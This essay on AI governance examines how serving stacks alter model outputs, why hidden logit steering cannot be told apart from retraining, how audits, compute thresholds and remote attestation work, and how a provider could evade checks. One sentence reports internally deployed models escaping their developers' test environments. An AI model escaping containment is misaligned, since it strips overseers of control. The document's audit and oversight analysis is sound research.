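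The 2025 paper explicitly does not try to distinguish the sources of change, so retraining, a new system prompt and a different chip all count. A change also does not imply that the model was substituted. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates substitution from cases in which behaviour changes even though the provider considers the model to have been the same throughout. Anthropic's 2025 sampler bug would belong in the second group.

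### Why a detected difference has no unique cause

Camargo's non-identifiability proposition, published in August 2026, explains why outputs alone cannot settle attribution in general. Fix a context, and let $P(w)$ be the probability that the base model gives to each next token $w$. Let $Q(w)$ be any other distribution that an operator might want to serve. The only condition is that $Q$ gives no probability to a token that $P$ rules out. This is a weak restriction, because the softmax gives every token at least a sliver of probability. With a strength $\lambda$ above zero, the operator sets the score in the logit-adjustment formula to

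$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

The adjustment multiplies each probability by $\exp(\lambda s(w))$, which gives

$$P(w)\exp(\lambda s(w)) = P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

Since $Q$ adds up to one, no rescaling is needed, and the service's answers follow $Q$ exactly. (Where $Q$ is zero, the score is minus infinity, which bans the token.) A service running a second model, trained to have the distribution $Q$ and used without adjustment, has identical outputs, but because of its weights rather than its inference policy.

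In the running example, the steered service starts from logits of 2.00, 1.87 and 1.53 and adds 0.69 to B's. Another developer could have trained a model that gives A, B and C logits of 2.00, 2.56 and 1.53 without steering, perhaps because its training data contained more praise for B. Both services recommend B about 52% of the time. An auditor who asks a million times will learn that percentage very precisely but still won't be able to tell which service is steered. The operator can reach any other target distribution the same way. For example, adding about −0.69, 0.54 and −0.22 to the three original logits gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20.

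Camargo calls the proposition deliberately simple, and it does not show that every explanation of a biased answer is equally plausible. The proof covers a single context, but a conversation has an enormous number of them. To imitate an arbitrary $Q$ throughout, the policy must be able to compute $Q$ after any possible sequence of words, which generally means running something as complex as a second model beside the first. This is feasible, since DExperts, a research method Camargo reviews, adjusts a model's output with the help of other models. But an operator who wanted a second model's behaviour could simply serve that model. The proposition matters more in practice for narrow aims, such as favouring one brand, where a small adjustment is enough and a modest amount of extra training could plausibly have a similar effect.

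The proposition also covers only exact equality. Real systems will seldom match to the last decimal, so in principle an auditor with enough samples could distinguish a steered model from a retrained one. The auditor would need to know in advance what each candidate would output and find prompts on which they differ. A few hundred queries would not be enough to tell a near match from an exact one. Camargo extends the argument to hidden prompts, retrieved text and steering vectors, though the proof covers only logit adjustment. The extension seems right in practice, since all of these can make the same product look better.

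### Narrowing the candidates

The proof assumes that the auditor sees outputs and nothing else. Extra information can rule out some explanations, sometimes quite cheaply.

Open weights help an auditor most in narrowing down the cause of a discrepancy. Suppose the auditor can run the advertised model and knows that it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the service recommends B 52% of the time, a changed temperature cannot alone explain the difference, because temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their order. Top-p can't put B ahead of A either. A sampler that wrongly dropped the most likely token would have removed A, but A still appears. The cause could still be a system prompt, retrieved text, steering, a logit adjustment or different weights. If the provider also disclosed its random seed, the auditor could recompute individual tokens.

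Log-probabilities help only if the provider's software calculates them before adjusting the logits. The service will then report, for example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 while its answers follow 0.30, 0.52 and 0.19, and the mismatch shows that something changed the logits after the model produced them. If the software calculates them afterwards, the reported values only describe the adjusted distribution more precisely. Cai and colleagues still rank log-probabilities as the strongest evidence available from software alone, but that evidence shows only that something differs. The values also vary with the chip and the serving engine, and a provider can decline to return them.

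Timing can hint at what kind of policy a service is running. A policy that runs a second model for every token should slow the service down, whereas a fixed bonus for one brand name would add almost no delay. Server load also affects speed, so a delay would be weak evidence on its own.

Another option is to assume that any substitute comes from a known list of models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that asks a service for random numbers or strings. Models produce biased answers to such requests, and the bias differs from model to model. IRIS compares the service's answers with those of models that the auditor has sampled beforehand, which lets it identify the likely substitute and estimate its share of the traffic. When 30% of requests went to a substitute, IRIS detected this 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7%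 of cases. The 85% average covers only pairs of models that an earlier trial had shown to be distinguishable. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on the same kind of bias and needs only one-token answers.

IRIS can name a substitute because its designers assume that the cause is a different base model. They exclude changes to temperature and decoding, reasoning that these earn the provider nothing. If the true substitute is missing from the library, the auditor may learn that something is wrong and get a lower bound on how often, but cannot identify the substitute. In a live trial, IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, which its designers attributed to differences in quantization and low-level software. These assumptions may be reasonable for a purchaser who wants to catch a cheap substitute, but a regulator looking for hidden steering could not adopt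 them, because they rule out steering as a cause.

Documents can identify the cause of a change, which none of these tests can do. A public record directly corroborates one of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2026. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may be connected with a similar redirection that Together AI announced for a DeepSeek model, but that is a guess based on the dates. The paper gives no cause for the other five.

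### A mirrored brand comparison

Suppose a consumer agency suspects that an assistant favours accounting product B because B's maker has paid for it to do so. Camargo suggests mirrored prompts for such cases, in which the tester asks the assistant to compare A with B, then B with A, and repeats both many times. The order is reversed because a model may favour whichever product the user names first.

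Suppose the agency asks each version 200 times, in fresh conversations, and requires a single recommendation. The assistant picks B in 58% of answers when A comes first and in 70% when B comes first. The 12-point gap is the effect of order. Averaging the two figures balances out that effect and gives a 64% preference for B, with a margin of error of about five points either way. If the figures had been 44% and 56%, the average would have been 50%, which would show no preference apart from the effect of order.

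The steered service in the running example would produce this 64%, since B's share of 0.52 is about 64% of the combined share of A and B. Without steering, the same model would choose B in 47% of such comparisons, but an agency with no access to the unsteered model would not know this. The neutral figure is not necessarily 50%, because an unsteered model may also prefer one product, and B may simply be better. The agency can test for that by giving the assistant identical descriptions of both products and swapping only the names. If the preference follows the name, the facts in the prompt are not causing it.

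At that point the agency would have good evidence that the service favours B by name on those dates and for those accounts, but no evidence of payment. B might have had more favourable coverage in the training data, the system prompt might mention B, or a logit policy might be raising the probability of B's name. If the agency had left web search on, the search step might be returning reviews from B's own website.

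The agency could next turn search off and see whether the preference disappears. If it does, retrieval becomes the most likely cause, but turning search off can also change the system prompt, as it does in some of Claude's chats. Comparing the app with the API has a similar flaw, because the two may differ in instructions, filters and routing all at once. If the weights are public, the agency can run them and find the 47% baseline. The extra 17 points would then have to come from something the provider did, which could include serving weights other than the ones it advertised.

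Finding no difference would not clear the provider either. Camargo describes policies whose strength depends on the user, and a policy aimed at, say, small businesses in one country would not affect an agency's new test accounts. He recommends repeating the comparison across paraphrases, languages, locations, account states and conversation histories, which multiplies the number of tests. Small effects also take more answers to detect. If the agency knew the 47% baseline exactly, fewer than 100 answers would usually be enough to catch a rise to 64%, but a rise of three points would take about 2,200 for an 80% chance of detection. A three-point rise could still be worth paying for across millions of recommendations.

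## The argument for regulating the served system, and the case for weights

Suppose the consumer agency has measured its 64% preference for product B and wants to know who put it there. More questions to the assistant won't tell it. Someone has to look at the serving stack, and the argument for giving an authority the power to look has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People come to harm through the outputs that an AI service gives them.
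2. The serving stack can change those outputs materially while the weights stay the same.
3. Tests from outside cannot always find the cause of an output.
4. Some authority therefore needs evidence about the stack itself.

Most current rules for the most powerful AI regulate the trained model rather than the served system, and they apply once training has used a certain amount of computation. There are good reasons for that choice, and the argument for regulating served systems doesn't refute all of them.

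### The premises and the objections to them

Users never touch the weights. They receive a recommendation or a piece of code, and any harm to them comes from that output as the provider served it. But some of the worst harms that people fear from AI involve no customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, and another whose poor security lets a foreign state steal an algorithmic secret. They also worry about models that learn to deceive during training, before anyone serves them. Internal use is already a practical concern, as a commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, mentions recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' test environments.

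The premise behind regulating the served system is sound for consumer harm and for misuse of a hosted service. It can also apply to internal deployments, which have their own serving stack with instructions, tool permissions and monitors that an inspector could examine. But it doesn't cover every risk, and is harder to apply to stolen secrets and deception learned in training.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. A phishing email is an ordinary email until someone attaches a malicious link, and the model never sees the page behind the link. They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, where the content is bad whatever anyone does with it. Their argument counts against relying on weights, but it also limits what inspecting a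 serving stack could achieve, since the served text may be harmless in itself. The host does have the advantage of being able to review an account's whole history of requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

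A system prompt can draw out a model's knowledge of virology or hide it, but it can't supply knowledge that training left out. This suggests that the weights limit what an operator can change, which is an objection to regulating the served system instead. Retrieval and tools weaken that objection because they bring in information that the weights lack. Operators can also change a great deal within the limits set by the weights. Filters alone account for the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in writing software exploits.

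Cloud platforms add their own rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI at the point of use, describes how Google's Vertex AI platform runs its own check for suspected child abuse on images that customers send to Anthropic's models, separate from Anthropic's filters. For some of those models, the platform also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever Anthropic's retention policy. The developer's documents therefore don't cover all the rules that apply to a customer's request.

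Most changes to a stack are probably trivial, and an operator might still object that inspecting them wastes everyone's time. But operators can't always tell in advance which changes matter. Anthropic's one-line instruction limiting Claude Code's wordiness passed weeks of testing and still made the product worse.

The premise about outside tests is sound, since outputs alone cannot in general distinguish a steered model from one trained to give the same answers. A stronger objection is that a regulator does not need to know the cause. If an assistant promotes a sponsor's product without disclosing the sponsorship, an authority could order the provider to stop and leave it to work out how. This objection seems largely right for a firm that controls its whole stack. It is weaker when a developer, a cloud platform and an integrator each control a part, because the authority has to direct the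 order to someone who can carry it out.

The cause of a bias also affects whether anyone is to blame and how to fix it. Training data that praises B may not involve any misconduct, but a paid, undisclosed adjustment to B's logit might well be misconduct. An operator can delete the adjustment in minutes but may need more training to remove a learned preference. Camargo adds that a finding of bias in a named model is incomplete if the bias came from a serving environment that can change.

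Evidence about the stack could consist of documents or an engineer's testimony, and would not require special hardware. Ball and Ramakrishnan would obtain it by regulating the company. Their illustrative rule applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and would cover that developer's training, security and deployment together. Similarly, Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, those that build the most capable models.

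Rules for large developers would cover their serving stacks, as well as risks that no record of the stack would show. But they would not cover a small firm that hosts someone else's open model, or the relays that sold mislabelled models. Also, nothing ties documents to the running system, just as nothing ties xAI's published prompts to the prompts actually in use. An authority that doesn't fully trust the operator needs some such link.

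Privacy is the more serious worry about inspection. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy law permits monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. This is a reason to ask operators about their policies before asking for their logs, since a hash of a system prompt or a filter contains no user conversations.

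### The case for weights

A model's weights contain whatever it learned in training. If it learned how to plan a cyberattack, a filter can keep the public from using that ability, but anyone who obtains the weights can use it without the filter. They can also write any system prompt or none. Further training can remove the model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed in experiments that Ansari cites.

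Safeguards also fail while the provider still controls them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. The usual advice is to combine several kinds of safeguard. *Position* (2026), a paper on placing hard limits on what models can do, distinguishes controls on training data, changes to the weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the deployed system. Each fails in a different way when used alone, so a regime that inspected only the guardrails would leave the other two unchecked.

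Rules on serving do not reach people who download an open model and run it themselves, because there is no provider to inspect and no platform through which the requests pass. This gap matters because open models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If those lags persist, a capability that providers filter today will be in freely downloadable weights in about half a year.

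Testing an open model properly also requires access to its weights. UK AISI recommends audits with full access to open models because auditors cannot use prompts and replies alone to assess what someone could do by modifying the models.

Another advantage of regulating weights is that a given file of weights does not change. It has one hash, and an evaluation of it still applies to the same file later. Ball and Ramakrishnan, making a different point, contrast medicines with banks. A drug that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, while a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Weights are like the drug, while a serving stack whose operator can edit the prompt at any time is much more like the bank and, like a bank, needs continuous supervision.

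Training is also easier to observe than serving. A large run needs so many chips and so much money that regulators can track these resources to see which companies are scaling up (Caputo 2025), and can roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, adds that training computation is fairly easy to define and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Serving consists of an enormous number of small requests. Some networks even split a single request between machines in different countries, so there is no obvious site to inspect.

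One argument for guarding weights may be weaker than it looks. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a model needs a great deal of computation for each answer, thieves and people who download open models must still pay for that computation. But his scenario assumed that training runs would level off at about the scale of GPT-4. Developers have since moved to larger runs, and a thief with a few valuable targets might be willing to pay for the computation.

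### Training-compute thresholds

The simplest rule about weights is a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, although the developer can rebut the presumption. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at $10^{26}$. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for these numbers. No model on the market had crossed $10^{26}$ when the Biden administration first used that threshold in 2023. The paper cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

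A threshold can also be too high for the model in question. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer, and the same model often does better if it gets longer to think. Spending more computation on each answer is known as inference scaling. Ord gives a rule of thumb for its effect, which amounts to

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

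where $C$ is a number of operations and $k$ is the factor by which the operator multiplies the computation spent on an answer. Take a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. If $k$ is 10,000, the right-hand side is 24 + 2.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with $10^{27}$. By the same formula, multiplying its inference by about 27 would be enough to match a model at the EU's line.

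In this example, the operator changes a setting in the serving stack without retraining the model. Anthropic made a similar change, in the opposite direction, to Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

The formula is rough. Extra thinking helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, and Ord warns that many methods reach a plateau where more computation stops helping. Those limits were already rising when he wrote, as OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. Epoch AI has since found that the frontier on its general capability index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so inference alone doesn't account for the whole difference.

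Agent software is a second way round the threshold. It gives a model tools and memory, lets it work through many steps, and can divide a task among several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. A training threshold applies to each model separately, so it may exempt them all. Distillation has a similar effect, because it trains a small model to reproduce much of a larger one's behaviour with a fraction of the computation.

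Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list awkward cases, such as computation used to generate training data or used on runs that failed and had to restart. If models come to learn continuously while in use, the boundary between training and serving may disappear.

Lawmakers could also count inference, but Ord sees a problem in principle, because current thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used the object. He suggests a compromise, with a lower limit of perhaps $10^{24}$ for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover more of the right models but make the rule more complicated. Training thresholds remain useful for deciding which developers deserve a closer look, and Ansari claims little more for them, but they are a poor guide to what a particular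 service can do.

### What regulators could use now

Ansari's September 2026 paper rates twenty mechanisms that regulators could use at the serving stage. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that reports about it are true, and seven enforce limits on it. The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as of May 2026.

| Readiness | What the rating means | Number | Examples |
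|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token accounting, output filters, rate limits, signed tool calls |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Attested inference |
| Needs research | Key components are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
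| Speculative | No production version exists | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

Fifteen out of twenty is less impressive than it sounds, because providers built most of these tools for billing, security and abuse prevention, and many of them depend on the provider's honesty. The fifteen include capability test reports, which require readers to trust that the developer ran the tests as described, and source logs, in which the model itself writes the citations.

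Most of the verification tools that could reduce this dependence are not yet available. Attested inference would let an outsider check which model ran inside protected hardware. The hardware is on sale, but none of the four companies offered such a check through its model API. Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to deploy, because producing one for a frontier model would cost orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could afford.

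Ansari then assesses how well each mechanism would stop developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of capability. He rates thirteen mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state-level deployer. Three offer partial protection against such a deployer (attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits), and the other seventeen are inadequate. A state can run the model on its own servers, where it controls the meters and filters and answers to no outside platform. Against deployers of middling capability, he rates only attested inference and signed tool calls as adequate.

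Someone who can fine-tune the model defeats a different set of tools. They can train away the model's refusals, but a separate filter may survive if it runs on a platform they don't control. Ansari acknowledges scoring most of these cases pessimistically.

These ratings are one author's judgements. An engineer from outside the field re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and agreed with the author on five. The engineer rated the other two, signed tool calls and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, one step more cautiously. Adopting the engineer's ratings would cut the deployable group from fifteen to thirteen. Nobody re-rated the adversary analysis, and parts of it look odd. For instance, it rates attested inference as adequate against a moderately capable fine-tuner but only partly effective against a weak one. The broad pattern, that tools which depend on a provider's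 cooperation do little against a provider that refuses it, is more believable than any single rating.

### Two test cases

Suppose a provider serves one open model in two countries, unsteered in the first and with the running example's logit adjustment in favour of B in the second. A rule about weights would treat both services the same, because the weights have the same hash and training history, and would miss the adjustment, which is the only difference between them. It would also miss Camargo's hypothetical state-imposed framing, which leaves the assistant's behaviour on other topics normal. A rule about served systems would require a separate account of each deployment.

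Deciding which country may ask for that account is harder. A query can come from one country and go to a provider based in a second, which runs it on a third country's chips in a data centre in a fourth. Even so, Ansari notes that much of the world has little leverage over training and could realistically govern only deployment.

The weights still matter in this case. If tests show that the model can help someone make a pathogen, both governments need to know, even if the provider filters such requests in one country, because a resident of that country might be able to reach the other country's service.

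If providers tune two models with different weights to give the same answers, the customer is in the same position with either, and a secret sponsorship would be equally objectionable in both. Yet a training threshold could cover one model and exempt the other. The served system is clearly the better unit to regulate for hidden advertising.

The served system is the wrong thing to regulate when the concern is theft, because two models that perform alike when served can differ once their serving stacks are removed. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came close to matching in this way on the exploit-writing tests, and an inspector who looked only at their answers would have rated the two services about the same. A thief who took both sets of weights could have run Fable 5 without its filters, and would have had a model as capable as Mythos 5 as well as Opus 4.8.

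## How confidential computing and remote attestation work

Remote attestation is the most developed way of linking an operator's documents to the system it actually runs. A chip in the server signs a statement identifying the software the server has loaded, and a remote party checks the signature. The technique is part of confidential computing, whose main purpose is to keep data secret from whoever runs the machine.

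Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but while a model processes a prompt, the prompt sits in the server's memory as readable text (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing moves the processing into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory.

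Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, describes how confidential virtual machines later removed most of that difficulty. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software. Several usually share one physical server, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. The processor keeps even the hypervisor out of a confidential virtual machine, and a provider can run an ordinary serving engine such as vLLM inside it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

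"Attestation" also has a looser meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses the word for assurances about a model's fairness or regulatory compliance, which are statements made by people and not signed by a chip.

### From a key in the chip to an encrypted question

Suppose a user wants to send the question about accounting software to a provider that runs its model in a confidential virtual machine. The user's software first checks the machine. The check depends on a secret key that the manufacturer built into the processor. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone verify signatures made with such keys. If the hardware works as intended, even a provider that owns the chip can't extract the key, so it can't forge a statement signed by the chip.

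When the virtual machine starts, each piece of software gets hashed before it runs, a process known as measured boot. The hashes go into a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

$$R_i = H(R_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

Here $c_i$ is the component that loads at step $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and the order in which they load. If the provider changes one line of an early component, every later value of the register changes, and nobody has a practical way to return the register to its old value.

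Tinfoil, a company that serves open models from TEEs, documents what the measurement covers in its system. The firmware loads first, followed by the core of the operating system. The processor measures both, along with a short line of start-up settings that contains the hash of a configuration file. The machine checks the file against that hash. The model weights load from disk only after the machine has booted, so the processor never measures them directly. The configuration file contains a commitment to them, which Tinfoil makes by dividing the weights into blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing the hashes together until one remains. The operating system checks each block against that final hash when reading it. A change to the weights would therefore fail this check unless the configuration file also changed, which would change the measurement.

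While the virtual machine runs, the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Debugging tools must also be off, since they let someone look inside a running program.

On request, the processor signs a report containing the measurement, the version of the chip's security firmware, whether debugging is possible, and a short field that software inside the virtual machine can fill in. The signature does not expire, so a provider could run the software it claims to run on Monday, save the report, switch to different software on Tuesday and keep showing customers Monday's report. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only a report made in response to it.

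*Remote Attestation*, from the documentation of the Canadian model developer Cohere, describes two ways to organise the exchange. On Cohere's AMD servers, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce and checks the evidence itself. On its Intel servers, an outside service called Intel Trust Authority sends the nonce, checks the evidence and signs a token that is valid for a few minutes, which the customer then checks. The Intel arrangement is simpler for customers, but they have to trust another party.

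A measurement is only a string of characters, so the checking party has to compare it with a published value that the right software should produce. At Tinfoil, an automated process on GitHub builds each release from the public configuration, calculates the expected measurement and records it in a transparency log, an append-only public record in which later alterations can be detected. The company can still change its software, but the new version will either fail the check or have a public entry in the log.

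All of this would be useless if the user's question then went to a different machine. An attacker in the middle could pass on a genuine report from a protected server along with an encryption key of the attacker's own. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open prototype of a confidential inference service, prevents this by putting the server's public key into the report. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys when it starts and keeps the private one in protected memory. The field that software can fill in then contains

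$$d = H(n \,\|\, k)$$

where $n$ is the nonce and $k$ the public key. The user's software computes $d$ again from the nonce and the key it received. If an attacker has substituted another key, the results differ and the user's software sends nothing. If they match, it encrypts the question so that only the holder of the private key, inside the virtual machine, can read it.

The same check can protect a model's weights. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company can store its weights there encrypted and keep the decryption key on a separate keyserver. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes the procedure. The virtual machine sends the keyserver a signed report that includes a newly generated public key. The keyserver encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back only if the report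 passes its check. The machine can then decrypt the weights inside its protected memory.

Whoever writes the keyserver's rules decides which software may use the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could edit those rules and decrypt the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions that the company is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run independent keyservers. These arrangements are meant to protect confidentiality, but they could also support oversight, because an auditor who ran a keyserver could refuse to release the weights to serving software it had not approved.

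### Joining the processor and the GPU

Most of a large language model's arithmetic runs on a GPU or another accelerator, a separate chip that the processor's report does not cover. If a provider ran the right software in a confidential virtual machine but attached a GPU in its ordinary mode, the processor's report would show no problem, yet the host could access prompts on their way to the GPU or in the GPU's memory.

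Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode. In this mode, the GPU exchanges only encrypted data with the CPU, blocks outside access to its memory and signs a report on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA says it fuses the signing key into the chip during manufacturing and never exposes the key to software or the host system.

Genuine reports from a processor and a GPU prove little if the two chips are in unrelated machines. Tinfoil solves this by checking each GPU's report during boot, using software that the processor has already measured. The machine does not start if a check fails, so a user who verifies the processor's report also knows that the GPUs passed. OpenPcc's virtual machine instead collects evidence from both chips and sends it to Intel Trust Authority, which signs one token for the pair.

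Several organisations may therefore sign part of the evidence behind a single answer:

| Signer | What the signature covers |
|---|---|
| AMD or Intel processor | Measurement of the virtual machine, debugging status, firmware version, hash of the encryption key |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware, driver and security settings |
| NVIDIA's attestation service | A verdict that the GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values |
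| Intel Trust Authority, where the provider uses it | A token confirming that the processor and GPU evidence passed the stated policy |
| The software's publisher or its build system | The measurements that the approved software should produce |

The provider does not need to sign any of the hardware evidence, which is the main attraction for someone who distrusts the provider. However, the provider usually publishes the software and so chooses what counts as approved.

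Practical tools for this are recent. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) reports that when a Stanford group built a private chat system on an NVIDIA H100 in 2025, it had to write its own code to protect the whole path from laptop to GPU because no ready-made code existed. Running large models this way is still awkward. NVIDIA's newer systems support confidential mode across up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them, but *OpenPcc* notes that nobody has yet specified how a joint attestation report should describe a model spread over several servers or over GPUs from different makers. Some accelerators also lack full support for confidential computing, which is why Anthropic designed a workaround in 2025.

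### Confidentiality, integrity and transparency

Customers usually buy confidential inference for confidentiality, meaning that the operator cannot read their data. Attestation also provides integrity, meaning evidence that the stated code ran. A system can have excellent confidentiality and integrity but almost no transparency, which is the ability of outsiders to read and understand that code. A regulator who wants to know why an assistant keeps recommending a particular product needs transparency as well.

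Suppose the provider writes the 0.69 adjustment in favour of B into a closed-source serving program, publishes the program's measurement and runs it in a TEE. Nobody at the company can read the user's question, and on every request the hardware report is genuine and matches the published measurement. An outsider who checks the report learns that the same program is running today as yesterday, but can't tell from it that the program favours B.

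Confidentiality can remove evidence. A provider that cannot read conversations has no log of them to give an investigator, although users can keep their own copies and an agency can still send test questions. Some designs also keep the deployed package secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the software image is encrypted and the TEE may fetch it only after attestation succeeds. This is sensible for a company that wants to run its proprietary model on someone else's machine, but an inspector would want the image to be open to examination.

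A less obvious conflict is over how much code to put inside the measured area. Security engineers prefer a small trusted program because it is easier to audit and rarely needs to change. A regulator who cares about inference policy would want to include the system prompt, sampler, filters and router, even though operators change these often. Proving which filters ran requires separate methods, but none of them can work on a component that the measurement leaves out.

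Providers can also offer different degrees of transparency. If a provider publishes only a measurement, outsiders can detect a change of software. If it publishes the compiled program, they can reverse-engineer it, which is slow and requires skill. Source code is much easier to read, but readers need to know that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a single party controls the build, nobody else can be sure that it hasn't secretly added something. They prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement.

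The source code does not have to be public. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe shared source, which only the model's owner and the service provider can inspect. They do not propose giving regulators this access, but the same arrangement could let an inspector rebuild a program and compare its measurement with that of the running program without making trade secrets public.

### What outsiders can check in existing designs

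OpenPcc, a prototype published in June 2026, runs on commercially available hardware. An inference node runs Llama 3 8B under vLLM in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100. A gateway forwards encrypted requests that it cannot read to the node, and stores recent attestation tokens so that the node doesn't have to produce a new one each time. The user's software checks Intel's signature on the token, compares the contents with its policy and confirms that the node's encryption key belongs to the attested machine. After each request, the node is supposed to wipe the prompt and the intermediate values the model computed from it, because an attacker could use those values to reconstruct the prompt.

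*OpenPcc* rates its own design and six others on seven properties, and gives its own the top score on all of them. But according to its discussion of future work, the prototype has no relay to hide users' internet addresses, so it does not yet provide the anonymity it is rated for. The prototype also boots from a standard Debian system, without the reproducible build or transparency log that the design calls for. An outsider can read the prototype's source but can't yet trace a live measurement back to it.

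The prototype's policy also looks lenient in two places. It accepts processors whose security updates are out of date. The checks listed for the node include a measurement of the virtual machine's firmware and several GPU settings, but no separate measurement of the operating system or vLLM. If that list is complete, a provider could alter the serving program and still pass. The design does call for measuring the application, so the missing measurement is probably a gap in the prototype that its developers could close.

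In 2025, Anthropic sketched a design for protecting data when the accelerator has no confidential mode. A small program called the loader runs in an isolated virtual machine, where it decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip measures the boot process, and a keyserver releases decryption keys only if the measurement is correct. The loader's memory is not encrypted the way TDX memory is, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor.

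Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so Anthropic can change it often without endangering confidentiality. A separate API server, which is outside the scope of the 2025 post, decrypts the user's prompt, turns it into tokens and handles most of the request logic. System prompts, routing and filters would probably be in these parts. A perfect attestation of the loader would therefore give a regulator strong evidence about who could read the data but very little about inference policy. Anthropic does suggest that the loader might one day refuse to run without a signature from a safety classifier, in which case the attestation would cover at least one filter. The company described the work as early research and promised no product, and *OpenPcc* found neither source code nor programs to inspect.

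Since 2024, Apple has used **Private Cloud Compute** for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes its servers' programs in a transparency log, and users' devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. Researchers can examine the compiled programs but cannot rebuild them all, because Apple has released only part of the source code. *OpenPcc* objects more strongly to the hardware. Apple originally made the chips, issued the certificates used to verify them and ran the service, so users had no independent party to rely on.

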